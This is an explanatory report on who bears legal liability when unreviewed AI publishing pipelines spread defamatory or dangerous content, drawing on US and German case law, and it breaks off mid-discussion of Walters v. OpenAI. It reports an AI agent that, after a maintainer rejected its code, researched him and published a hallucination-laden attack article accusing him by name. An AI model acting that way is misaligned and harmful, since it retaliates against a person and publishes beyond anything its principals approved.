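# Who is liable when an unreviewed AI pipeline publishes harmful content

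## What an unreviewed AI pipeline is and who stands behind it

An unreviewed AI pipeline is an automated process that writes text with an AI model and publishes it before any person has examined its substance. Some local news websites, crime-alert apps and software agents with their own blogs work this way. Such a pipeline can publish a falsehood about a real person, or advice that injures a reader who trusts it. Several people and companies have contributed to the text without reading it, and a court has to decide which of them, if any, must pay damages. Most of the rules it will use were developed for newspapers, internet forums and factory goods.

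Nobody has a firm count of these pipelines. By 17 March 2026, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, had listed 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. To be listed, a site had to show strong evidence of publishing without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles. Elsewhere NewsGuard describes the same 3,006 sites by other criteria (detection software, no disclosure of AI use, a misleading appearance) and does not mention oversight, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many go unreviewed. NewsGuard puts the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 for France alone. NewsGuard's list also includes French sites, so the two counts must use very different methods.

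AI pipelines appeal to publishers because they cut costs. Patch, an American network of local news sites, grew from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 within months without hiring anyone, a company manager said in GBH's *Local Gannett owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025). Patch's software builds newsletters from community submissions and websites that people have vetted. Content farms have no such sources, and many make their money from ads that automated exchanges place without regard to the quality of the page.

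### From source to page

A pipeline starts with a program that collects raw material on a schedule, such as news feeds, council agendas, court records or police radio. CrimeRadar, a phone app from TownTalk, uses AI to summarise first-responder audio and turns the summaries into map entries and alerts. Other pipelines start with published journalism. *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (Payne, 2026) reconstructs how the South Florida Standard took articles from real outlets, ran them through AI and republished them under the names of reporters who did not exist.

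Mistakes can enter at this stage, before a model writes anything. A site called London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors. Tameez (2026) noted in *A group of AI-generated local news websites* that the source appeared to be a Connecticut newspaper's report about Enfield, Connecticut. Even if the article had matched its source exactly, it could still have misinformed readers in north London.

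Next the program builds a prompt, the instruction sent to the model. The operator usually writes a template once, and the software inserts new source text into it for each article. Outsiders rarely see these templates, but a different site, North London News, published traces of its own. Tobitt found subheadings there that read "Inverted Pyramid Structure" (the newspaper convention of putting the most important facts first), as reported in *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’*. One housing story included a paragraph of the model's planning text, which described an article with detailed attributions, a neutral tone and questions chosen to rank well in search engines.

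The model then generates the article in fragments, each a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. If the template calls for attributed quotes and the source has too few, the likely continuation is often an invented quote, which engineers call a hallucination. The same housing story cited a residents' association and its chair, neither of which seems to exist. *How AI is polluting the internet*, by Enfield Dispatch, one of the local publishers whose stories the site reworked, also reports fake councillors and organisations. In *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers*, Richman (2026) found that two months of articles on another site, News-USA Today, named five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who do not work there.

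Some pipelines run automated checks before publication. Software can reject a draft that is too short, duplicates an earlier page or contains a forbidden word, and a second model can compare the draft with its source. That comparison may catch an invented quote, but it won't catch the wrong Enfield, because in that case the source itself was the wrong one to use. Many sites seem to skip even the easy checks. In April 2026 the website Space Daily published an article whose first sentence was a chatbot's announcement that it had its sources and would now write the piece. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes this example in a running list of such failures.

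Publication takes seconds. The software passes the text to the site's content system, which adds a headline, a byline and a picture and puts the page online. Search engines index it, other sites rewrite it, readers share it, and AI search summaries may draw on it. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers picked up pages from sites of unknown origin that posed as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Huo's point concerns who was behind the sites, which were not necessarily AI-written. Correcting the original page does not change copies that others have already made.

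### Where a person could step in

In this report, a pipeline counts as reviewed only if a competent person examines the substance of the text, including its facts, before publication. Every pipeline involves people who choose the sources, write the template and decide which checks to run. Someone may also sample pages after they go live or answer complaints. None of this counts as review. Correcting a page after publication is worthwhile, but the first readers have already seen the error. For example, the makers of CrimeRadar review errors as they come to light and use them to improve the app's audio processing, according to the Athol Daily News, but by then the alerts have gone out.

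The line between reviewed and unreviewed pipelines is blurry in practice. One AI-assisted reporter produces most of the business site Quartz, publishing more than 50 stories a day (Waugh 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories*). In an eight-hour day, that leaves under ten minutes to find each story, prompt the AI, read the output and post it. Ten minutes may be enough to check a summary of a company's earnings release, but probably not an accusation of crime.

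A published policy doesn't prove that anyone reviewed a particular article either. Brown Brothers Media, the owner of Space Daily, says that human editors now review and approve articles before publication. The investigation summarised in Tobitt's list found that the group's sites were still publishing what looked like wholly AI-generated pieces, including personal essays, under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team". Outsiders, including anyone who wants to sue, often can't tell from the page whether a person read the article before it was published.

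### The people behind the text, and the people in front of it

The developer builds the AI model and has usually never heard of the site that uses it. The operator sets up the pipeline and publishes the output. The EU's AI Act would call most operators "deployers". A host, such as a web-hosting company or a social network, stores or displays material that others supply. A search service points readers to the page. The reader may act on the text, and the person harmed may be the reader or someone who never visited the site.

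One company can fill several of these roles. A search firm that generates its own summaries with its own model is the developer, operator and search service. The operator can also be the hardest party to find. North London News lists a media group as its owner, but Tobitt could find no other trace of the group, and an email to one of the site's two addresses bounced.

Content from an unreviewed AI pipeline can cause four kinds of harm. A false accusation damages a reputation, and bad medical or safety advice can injure someone. Publishing private information hurts people even when the information is true. A false story can also cost money. For example, The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* describes a content farm that published a false report about Coca-Cola in October 2025.

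### Documented incidents

Crime apps offer some of the clearest cases. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* (August 2025) cites three sources who said the app Citizen was sending out AI-written alerts that no person had checked. One turned a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident". Others exposed people's names and licence plates. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) recounts that in December an AI crime app falsely announced that someone had shot a teenager in downtown Columbia, Missouri. The police chief put out a statement the same night about automated monitors of dispatch radio. In Bend, Oregon, police traced a false alert about an officer to software that had rendered "Shop with a Cop", a holiday outing in which officers buy toys with children, as "shot with a cop". A police spokeswoman complained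 in Futurism's *Radio Slop* that "there's no accountability".

The best-documented attack on a named individual happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project requires any new code to have a human behind it who understands the change, so Shambaugh turned down a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act on its own from somebody's computer. After the rejection, the agent went through Shambaugh's coding history and posted an article of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that some of the article's details were hallucinated.

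The operator later came forward anonymously. They had told the agent to set up a website, blog often, and schedule and manage its own tasks. Their replies to it were mostly five to ten words long, including "you respond, dont ask me". They wrote of the attack, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". They had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single developer could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

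The operator's account is open to doubt because the operator cannot be verified and gains by playing down their own part. Shambaugh put the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. In favour of the first, he cites the speed of the research and writing, which took place within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, but he also set out the evidence against his estimate. The technology site Ars Technica later withdrew an article about the affair, written by a human, because it contained quotes that AI had fabricated, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

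### The teacher and the medicine

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to follow. A small company runs a news site covering several hundred towns. Its software collects public records and news feeds and sends them to a model that the company rents from a large developer. The software then publishes 2,000 articles a day on a web host's servers, and nobody reads them first.

One morning the site reports that prosecutors have charged a local teacher with theft, and gives her name and her school. Prosecutors had charged a different woman with the same name, and the software matched her court record to the teacher's page on a school website. The same day the site publishes an article on children's fevers. The health leaflet in the feed was correct, but the model attached the volume meant for a weak syrup to concentrated drops, so the article gives about three times the right dose.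 A parent follows it and the child ends up in hospital.

The mistake about the teacher came in with the source material, so checking the draft against the court record would not have caught it. The model got the dose wrong when it generated the draft, so checking the draft against its source might have caught that mistake. A person would have caught both by comparing dates of birth and reading the leaflet next to the draft.

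### The legal vocabulary

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) says that a claimant in the United States must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to a third party, fault, and damage. Telling one other person counts as publication. To show fault, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Libel lawyers call mix-ups between people "juxtaposition". The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* gives the example of Jeffrey Battle, an aerospace educator who sued Microsoft after Bing combined his details with those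 of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. The EU has no common defamation law, and in some member states the publisher must prove that the statement was true.

Intermediary immunity protects services that carry other people's content. The American version is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. It does not protect a service for content it creates itself. The EU's counterpart, the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, requires a host that learns of illegal content to act quickly to remove it or block access in order to keep the exemption.

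Product liability holds the maker of a defective product responsible for the injuries it causes. In its classic form the liability is strict, so the injured person must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product may be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. American courts often judge design and warnings by what was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. Product liability law developed around physical injury and property damage, and traditionally hasn't covered harm to reputation.

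All of these concern civil liability, in which the person harmed sues and receives any money awarded. In regulatory liability, an agency or attorney general brings the case against a company, and the usual result is a fine or an order, neither of which compensates the victim. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 creates only regulatory liability. It allows fines of up to $200,000 per violation for certain intentional abuses of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can owe a victim damages even if it broke no regulatory rule, and it can be fined for a violation that harmed no one.

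The winner of a civil case may ask for damages, an injunction, or both. Damages are money for harm already done. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to take a page down, and disobeying it is contempt of court. American judges have long been wary of injunctions against speech because an order not to publish looks like censorship under the First Amendment. Some will now forbid repeating a statement once a court has found it defamatory. European courts grant injunctions against speech more readily.

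## When a machine's text counts as someone's statement

To win damages or an injunction, the teacher has to show that the false article reached someone other than her and that the defendant communicated it. One reader in her town is enough for the first requirement. The second would be easy to prove against a newspaper, where a reporter wrote the words and an editor approved them. But nobody at the news site wrote or read the accusation, so the operator can try arguing that it made no statement.

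### Publishers, distributors and people who repeat things

American defamation law treats those who spread a text differently depending on their role. A publisher, such as a newspaper or a book company, can be liable for defamatory content as if it had written it. A distributor of others' publications, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or should have known that the text was defamatory. A telephone company is even less exposed to liability. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), New York's highest court held that the company had not published the recorded messages that a subscriber played to callers over its equipment.

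A claimant suing a publisher still has to prove fault about whether the statement was true. If the defendant is a distributor, the claimant has to prove what the distributor knew, or had reason to know, about that particular text. A federal court in New York applied the distributor rule to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe carried a newsletter that an outside company wrote and uploaded before CompuServe had any chance to review it. The judge compared the service to a library and dismissed the claim.

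The distributor rule makes sense when someone else is the publisher. CompuServe distributed a newsletter that had its own author, whom the injured person could sue. The operator of an unreviewed pipeline would also like to be treated as a distributor, since it never reads its articles and would be safe from liability until somebody complained. But unlike CompuServe's newsletter, those articles have no separate author to sue.

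A site that repeats a false accusation is liable as if it had made the accusation first, even if it attributes the accusation to a named source. This rule covers sites like the South Florida Standard, which ran other outlets' articles through AI. If the original article libelled someone, so does the rewrite, and the person harmed can sue both publishers. Most American states protect fair and accurate reports of court records, but the article about the teacher was not accurate, because the record concerned another woman.

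American courts generally treat a web page as published once, on the day it goes up, so the time limit for suing does not restart with each visitor. A substantial revision can restart it. A pipeline that regenerates its old stories every night might keep restarting the time limit without anyone having decided to.

### Did the operator make the statement?

The operator chose the system and controls the site, and no other person decided to post the article. These facts support treating the operator as the publisher of whatever its pipeline posts.

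Someone who sets up a pipeline chooses the system but not the individual sentences it publishes. However, the law does not require a publisher to have read the text or known that it was defamatory. Communicating it intentionally or carelessly is enough. A newspaper's owner is responsible for the paper even if asleep when it is printed, though the owner's liability usually passes through an employee who wrote or approved the article. An unreviewed pipeline has no such employee, so a court has to connect the choice of system directly to the statement.

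Two German courts have done so. On 29 February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court (6 O 151/23) ruled on a portal that automatically published company information taken from official register notices. The portal had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. Its operator pointed out that the process ran without human involvement, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software. SR Legal's *Legal Monitor Q4 2024* lists the judgment under the heading "Liability of a Portal Operator for Incorrectly Programmed AI", although software that matches notices to companies is much simpler than a language model. The mistake resembled the one about the teacher, in that the software attached damaging information to the wrong subject.

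On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm considered a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. Someone had asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, although neither had completed specialist training. In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The website itself had never made these claims. A consumer association sued under the law against misleading advertising. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers.

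The judges ruled against the company even assuming this was true, according to the full judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online. They relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a contract drawn up by software as the act of the company that offered the software. The Hamm judges acknowledged that the contract software assembled clauses people had written, whereas Aesthetify's chatbot may have composed its own sentences. They thought this made no difference, since in both cases people had decided to put the software on the website but had not decided on the particular answer.

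The judges treated Aesthetify's response to the association's complaint as evidence of control. The company switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for specialist, and installed a filter that suppressed the word in answers. The false claims stopped. This is weaker evidence than the judges thought, because Aesthetify knew which word to block only after the complaint. The judges' answer in that case was that people choosing a cosmetic surgeon were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have tested the question before launch. A news site can't write a filter in advance for every teacher its software might confuse with a defendant, but it can hold back any article that accuses a named person of a crime until someone has read it. That is enough control to make the article the operator's own act, though it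 leaves open how much care the operator owed.

Controlling the site would not be enough if the operator had not also chosen the system that writes the text. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a jury could find a tavern's owners liable for leaving up a libel about a woman on the washroom wall after a caller had told the bartender about it. Before the call, they had only owned the wall, whereas a pipeline's operator has also installed the system that writes the text.

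The remaining point is that nobody else decided to post the article. Aesthetify invoked the rules for businesses, such as online marketplaces, that give other people an opportunity to break the law and only have to take reasonable precautions against it. The Hamm judges replied that those rules require a third party, and that a chatbot isn't one. In a ruling on Google's AI search summaries, Munich's regional court noted that the victims could not sue the owners of the source websites instead, because those owners had never made the false statements (LG München I, 2026).

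Some pipelines do involve other people. Patch's newsletters draw on submissions from residents, and a resident who sends in a lie has made a statement too. Chatbot users can also steer the answer, and the Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a slanted question. The invented news site has no users of that kind. Its source material comes from people, but the operator is liable for repeating a libellous source, and the author of an accurate source has said nothing false.

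These German cases may be less helpful to American courts than they look. Under German law, a claimant can get an injunction against whoever directly caused an interference without proving fault, so a court can attribute a text to an operator without asking whether anyone was careless. Apart from the costs of the lawsuit, Aesthetify had to pay only €260 plus interest towards the association's warning letter, though it risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The ruling was also not final in June 2026. The law firm CMS notes that the Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

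On 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), one of Berlin's two regional courts, refused a perfume company's request for an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation fragrances. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats this decision and the Munich one as part of the same debate. The Berlin claims concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so the decision offers little guidance on who is liable for a false accusation against a person.

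### The defence that the AI did it

The best-known attempt to blame the software came from Air Canada, at least as a tribunal understood the airline's position. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. The chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

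In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

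The decision gives limited guidance on this question. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which protects people who rely on what a business tells them. Air Canada owed a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The teacher was never a customer of the news site, and her complaint is that other people believed what it published. Air Canada also barely defended itself, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms that it never produced. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. DLA Piper (2026) reads the ruling together with the Hamm judgment and sees early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content.

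Air Canada used the word "agent", which companies now routinely apply to their software, but in law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of agency law from 2006, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the article about the teacher is the operator's statement, much as a typed letter is the statement of the person who typed it.

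If a court treated the software as an agent anyway, the operator's liability would depend on the kind of agent. If the court compared the software to an employee, the operator would be liable for wrongs committed in the course of its work, which includes writing articles. The teacher would be no worse off on the question of publication, but she might then have to show that the "employee" was at fault, and it is unclear what carelessness or knowledge would mean for a program. If the court compared the software to an independent contractor, the operator would usually not be liable at all. The teacher would be left with a claim against the software, which owns nothing and which no court can order to pay. Operators could then reduce their liability by picking software that acts more independently, which is a strong reason to prefer the instrument view.

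The instrument view fits less well when an agent chooses its own target, as MJ Rathbun did with Scott Shambaugh, according to its operator. Still, the operator had set the agent up to publish blog posts without approval, and it published one. Shambaugh estimated a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, which matters a great deal for proving malice but has no bearing on who published the post.

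California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 added, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Maggy Krell, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, had in mind cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm, and called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the section doesn't limit "harm" to physical injury, so on its face it also covers a damaged reputation.

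AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The teacher would still have to prove every element of defamation, and defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how far others share the blame).

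An operator may not tell a California court that the model acted by itself, but those exceptions let it argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. Judges will have to decide when the second argument is only the first one reworded. The foreseeability argument should rarely succeed when a model invents facts, since anyone who runs a news pipeline in 2026 has had ample warning that models do this. A developer can make a better argument, that an operator connected the developer's model to court records with no way to tell apart two women with the same name. AB 316 allows that argument, which concerns causation and shared blame.

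### Does the developer publish anything?

The developer's part is harder to classify, because its server sends the article only to the operator's software, and no one at either company reads it on the way.

Defamation requires that the statement reach a person who understands it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had not sent the false alerts about 6,332 of them to any business, but those people argued that it had published the alerts to its own staff and to the companies that printed its letters. The Court answered in a footnote that the precedents generally require evidence that someone actually read the document, and that merely processing it is not enough.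 The case was about who may sue in federal court, so the footnote does not bind state judges in a libel case, but it suggests that sending text from one server to another is not publication.

It would be strange if the developer escaped liability because nobody read the article on the operator's server, when thousands of people read it on the site an hour later. An author who sends a manuscript to a newspaper that prints it unread has taken part in publishing it once somebody reads it. Like the author, the developer supplied the words, and it sells its model knowing that some customers publish the results. But it does not know which customers do, it did not choose the subject, and the same request could produce a draft that the customer throws away.

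I expect the developer's liability to depend on how much of the publishing it has taken on. If it rents out a general-purpose model to an operator that writes its own template and runs its own site, the developer looks more like a supplier than a publisher. The case against the developer is stronger if it sells a tool that writes articles and posts them automatically, because it has designed the step that publishes the text.

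German law offers a middle position. A person who knowingly contributes to an unlawful interference without directly causing it can face an injunction if they had the legal power to prevent it and failed to make the checks reasonably expected of them. The Hamm and Munich judges both set out this rule in rulings that held the companies before them directly responsible. The rule might well cover a developer that did nothing after learning that its model kept producing a false claim.

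None of this helps a developer that runs its own chatbot. A false answer about someone is published as soon as one other person reads it, and the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google concerns such answers. The teacher would struggle to sue if only she saw the answer, because a lie told only to her does not damage her reputation with others. If her lawyer asked the question to gather evidence, an American court might say that she had invited the publication. Damages are also usually small when there is only one reader, unless that reader is the head of her school.

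Developers sometimes publish a model's output directly to the public. LG Hamburg (2025) issued an injunction on 23 September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over a false statement about a German association that Grok's account had posted on the social network X. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* summarises the order. There was no independent operator between the model and its readers, so the difficulty about server-to-server communication did not arise.

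### The teacher's article

The news site published the accusation against the teacher when someone other than her first read the page, which she can prove with server logs or the testimony of a neighbour who saw it. The operator chose the software, gave it the records and let it post without approval, so it cannot shift responsibility for the statement to the model. California law bars it from even arguing that the model is responsible. The court clerk who wrote the record and the school that listed its staff said nothing false.

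Leaving aside any immunity, the company that hosts the site is at most a distributor, and it has no reason to know about the article until the woman it wrongly accuses complains. The developer is a poor target because its model wrote up an accusation that the operator's software had already attached to her by mistake, and sent the result to a machine rather than a person.

If another site's pipeline copies the story, that site's operator has published a libel of its own, even though no one there has read the story either. The first operator may also have to pay for the damage the copy does, because it could reasonably expect other sites to repeat its news.

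## Fault when nobody read the text

The teacher can prove that the news site's operator published the accusation against her, but in an American court she must also prove that the operator was at fault. Judges usually look for fault in what a reporter or editor knew, suspected or failed to check, but nobody at this site read the article before publication.

### Negligence and actual malice

For most of American history, libel claimants did not have to prove fault. The publisher had to prove that its statement was true or pay damages. The Media Law Resource Center (2023) quotes an English textbook that attributes this rule to "the absurd presumption that every defamation is false". In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner sued the newspaper over mistakes in a civil-rights advertisement. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment required public officials to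 prove actual malice, and later decisions extended the requirement to public figures. The evidence must be clear and convincing, which is a higher standard than more likely than not.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets each state choose its own standard for claims by private people as long as it requires some fault, and almost all have chosen negligence. Under that standard, the court compares what the publisher did with what a reasonably careful publisher would have done. If the story is of public concern, a private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, which includes humiliation, distress and lost work. To recover punitive damages or presumed damages, which a jury can award without evidence of loss, the claimant must prove actual malice.

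The teacher is probably a private figure, but Connecticut's highest court classed a public-school teacher as a public official in *Kelley v. Bonney* (1992). Courts in several other states have refused to do so. If she works in a state that follows Connecticut's approach, she may have to prove actual malice to recover anything.

Actual malice depends mainly on what the defendant believed about the statement's truth, not on spite. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a Louisiana candidate read on television a union member's claim that money had passed between a union boss and a deputy sheriff. The candidate had not checked the claim and had no particular reason to think his source reliable. The Supreme Court held that this was not reckless, because the claimant must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement. A jury may infer such doubts if the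 defendant made the story up, if the story is wildly improbable, or if there were obvious reasons to distrust the source. The Court adopted this test while acknowledging the complaint that it rewards ignorance.

A publisher can still be at fault for deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper had printed a damaging accusation against a candidate for judge. The candidate had given the paper tapes that might have cleared him, but nobody there listened to them or interviewed a key witness. The Court called this "purposeful avoidance of the truth" and upheld the verdict against the newspaper.

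*Sullivan* also settled whose state of mind counts. The newspaper's own files contained articles that contradicted the advertisement, but the staff who accepted it had not looked at them. The Court held that a claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had the knowledge themselves, and that having the articles on file was not enough. This helps the pipeline's operator, because no person had opened the court record on its server that gave the other woman's date of birth.

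### What the operator knows

Actual malice concerns the particular statement in dispute, so an operator accused of it can argue that it had no serious doubts about the article on the teacher, even though it was confident that something on the site that day was false. It knew that its software got some articles wrong, but it didn't know which ones, because nobody read them.

This works only if general knowledge of errors can amount to doubt about one article. Suppose that one article in 200 says something false about a named person. At 2,000 articles a day, the site publishes about ten such falsehoods daily, yet the operator could honestly say that any single article was very probably accurate. The Supreme Court described actual malice in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) as a high degree of awareness that the statement is probably false, and a chance of one in 200 is far below that. Newspaper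 editors also know that something in tomorrow's paper will be wrong, and if that knowledge were enough for actual malice, every false statement they printed would meet the standard.

The answer changes as the error rate rises, and the site-wide average may be the wrong rate to use. Suppose the software links names in court records to people's web pages by name alone, and three women in the county share a name. Without any other clue, a match to one of them is wrong two times out of three. An operator who understood this would have reason to doubt every article of that type, and therefore any particular one. An operator who never worked out the odds might escape a finding of actual malice, because *St. Amant* requires real doubts, but failing to work out the odds may still be negligent.

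Choosing not to employ a reviewer is not actual malice by itself, since failing to check is reckless only if something has raised a doubt. The Ohio newspaper in *Harte-Hanks* had the tapes and a reason to play them. Someone who sets up a pipeline decides once not to review thousands of articles that don't exist yet. A claimant can argue that this is avoiding the truth wholesale, but courts would have to stretch *Harte-Hanks* to agree. MJ Rathbun's operator plainly did not want to be consulted, but that is different from suspecting that a particular post was false.

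Claimants would do better to look for warnings. A checking program may have flagged the draft, and someone may have configured the site to publish flagged drafts anyway. Or an engineer may have written to a manager about mismatched names. Either would be evidence that someone knew of possible problems in a narrow group of articles that included the false one.

The model's own "knowledge" cannot substitute for a person's. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) use words like "lie" and "hallucinate" in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, but explain that they do not mean the AI acts consciously or with purpose. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack the intentions that some kinds of liability require. They would instead judge the people who use the programs by objective standards.

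Under the existing negligence standard, a private claimant only has to show that a careful publisher would have checked the article, not that the operator doubted it. The error rate counts against the operator, because the more often the software mixes people up, the more a careful publisher would do about it. A jury can also directly assess the decision to publish unreviewed accusations of crime, without having to work out what anyone was thinking.

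### Volokh's answer: notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the best-known attempt to fit these rules to AI, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued tentatively that an AI company could meet the actual malice standard if it had received actual notice of a particular falsehood in its software's output and refused to act. Before such notice, the company is very unlikely to know that its program will defame a particular person.

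In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh gives the example of a man, "R.R.", about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution, complete with made-up quotes attributed to real publications. R.R. writes to the company to point out that the quotes do not exist, so someone there now knows. Without changing the model, the company could add a filter that checks each output against a table of claims it has learned are false. Volokh argues that if the company does nothing and the program repeats the claim, the company is communicating a statement it knows to be false, or is at least reckless about whether it is false.

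The filter would miss some versions of the falsehood, because a model words it differently each time, and it would block some innocent mentions of R.R. Volokh thinks that reasonable steps should be enough, and that a company claiming it can't take them should have to prove it. A company would have to deal with quotes that appear in no source, but it would not have to investigate every dispute about a credible source. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop that learns one of its books is libellous.

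Private claimants need to prove only negligence, and Volokh suggests precautions that a company might be careless to omit in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. The software could check its own output again whenever a draft seems to accuse someone of misconduct, and it could stop using quotation marks if it can't verify quotes. Volokh also noticed that a 100-page OpenAI document on the risks of GPT-4 never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A jury might think a company careless if it had not considered the risk of defamation.

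These suggestions suit the operator of a news pipeline at least as well as the developer of a chatbot. An operator can look up a name in its own source records, which a general chatbot often can't do. The operator also decides which subjects the site covers.

John Goldberg, a torts scholar, reviewed Volokh's article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell and found most of the analysis persuasive, but he expected fewer successful claims. Someone who loses a job because an employer read a hallucination has a strong case, but someone who only discovers that a chatbot produces false statements about them, and can't say who has seen the statements, will struggle to prove that they caused any harm. Goldberg also thought Congress might protect the industry, as it had protected internet services in the 1990s, and he worried more about too little liability than too much.

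According to another Jotwell review, the legal scholar Nina Brown argues that developers will almost never have the state of mind that defamation law requires, and turns to product liability instead. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, published a proposal that would make an AI provider liable only if, among other conditions, the claimant suffered actual harm and the provider unreasonably failed to act after adequate notice. That would be a poor rule for the teacher, because her school could suspend her on the morning the article appeared, before she had found out where to complain.

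Notice is also less useful against a page that is already online. Courts generally judge actual malice as of the moment of publication, and in *Sullivan* the newspaper's refusal to retract did not prove it. American law treats a web page as published once, so a later complaint is weak evidence of what the operator believed at publication. Volokh's proposal fits chatbots well because a chatbot publishes afresh with every answer. For a news pipeline, notice matters most when the software repeats the accusation in a newsletter, a follow-up or a rewritten version of the page.

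### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first of three American lawsuits against AI developers went badly for the plaintiff. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia over an answer that ChatGPT gave to one person. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, was researching a lawsuit that the foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. When Riehl then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link, the ABA Journal reports, but after further requests it invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that this was false and never published it.

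In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let the case proceed without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, 2024). After the parties had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial, and its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) described Walters as a nationally known public figure. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

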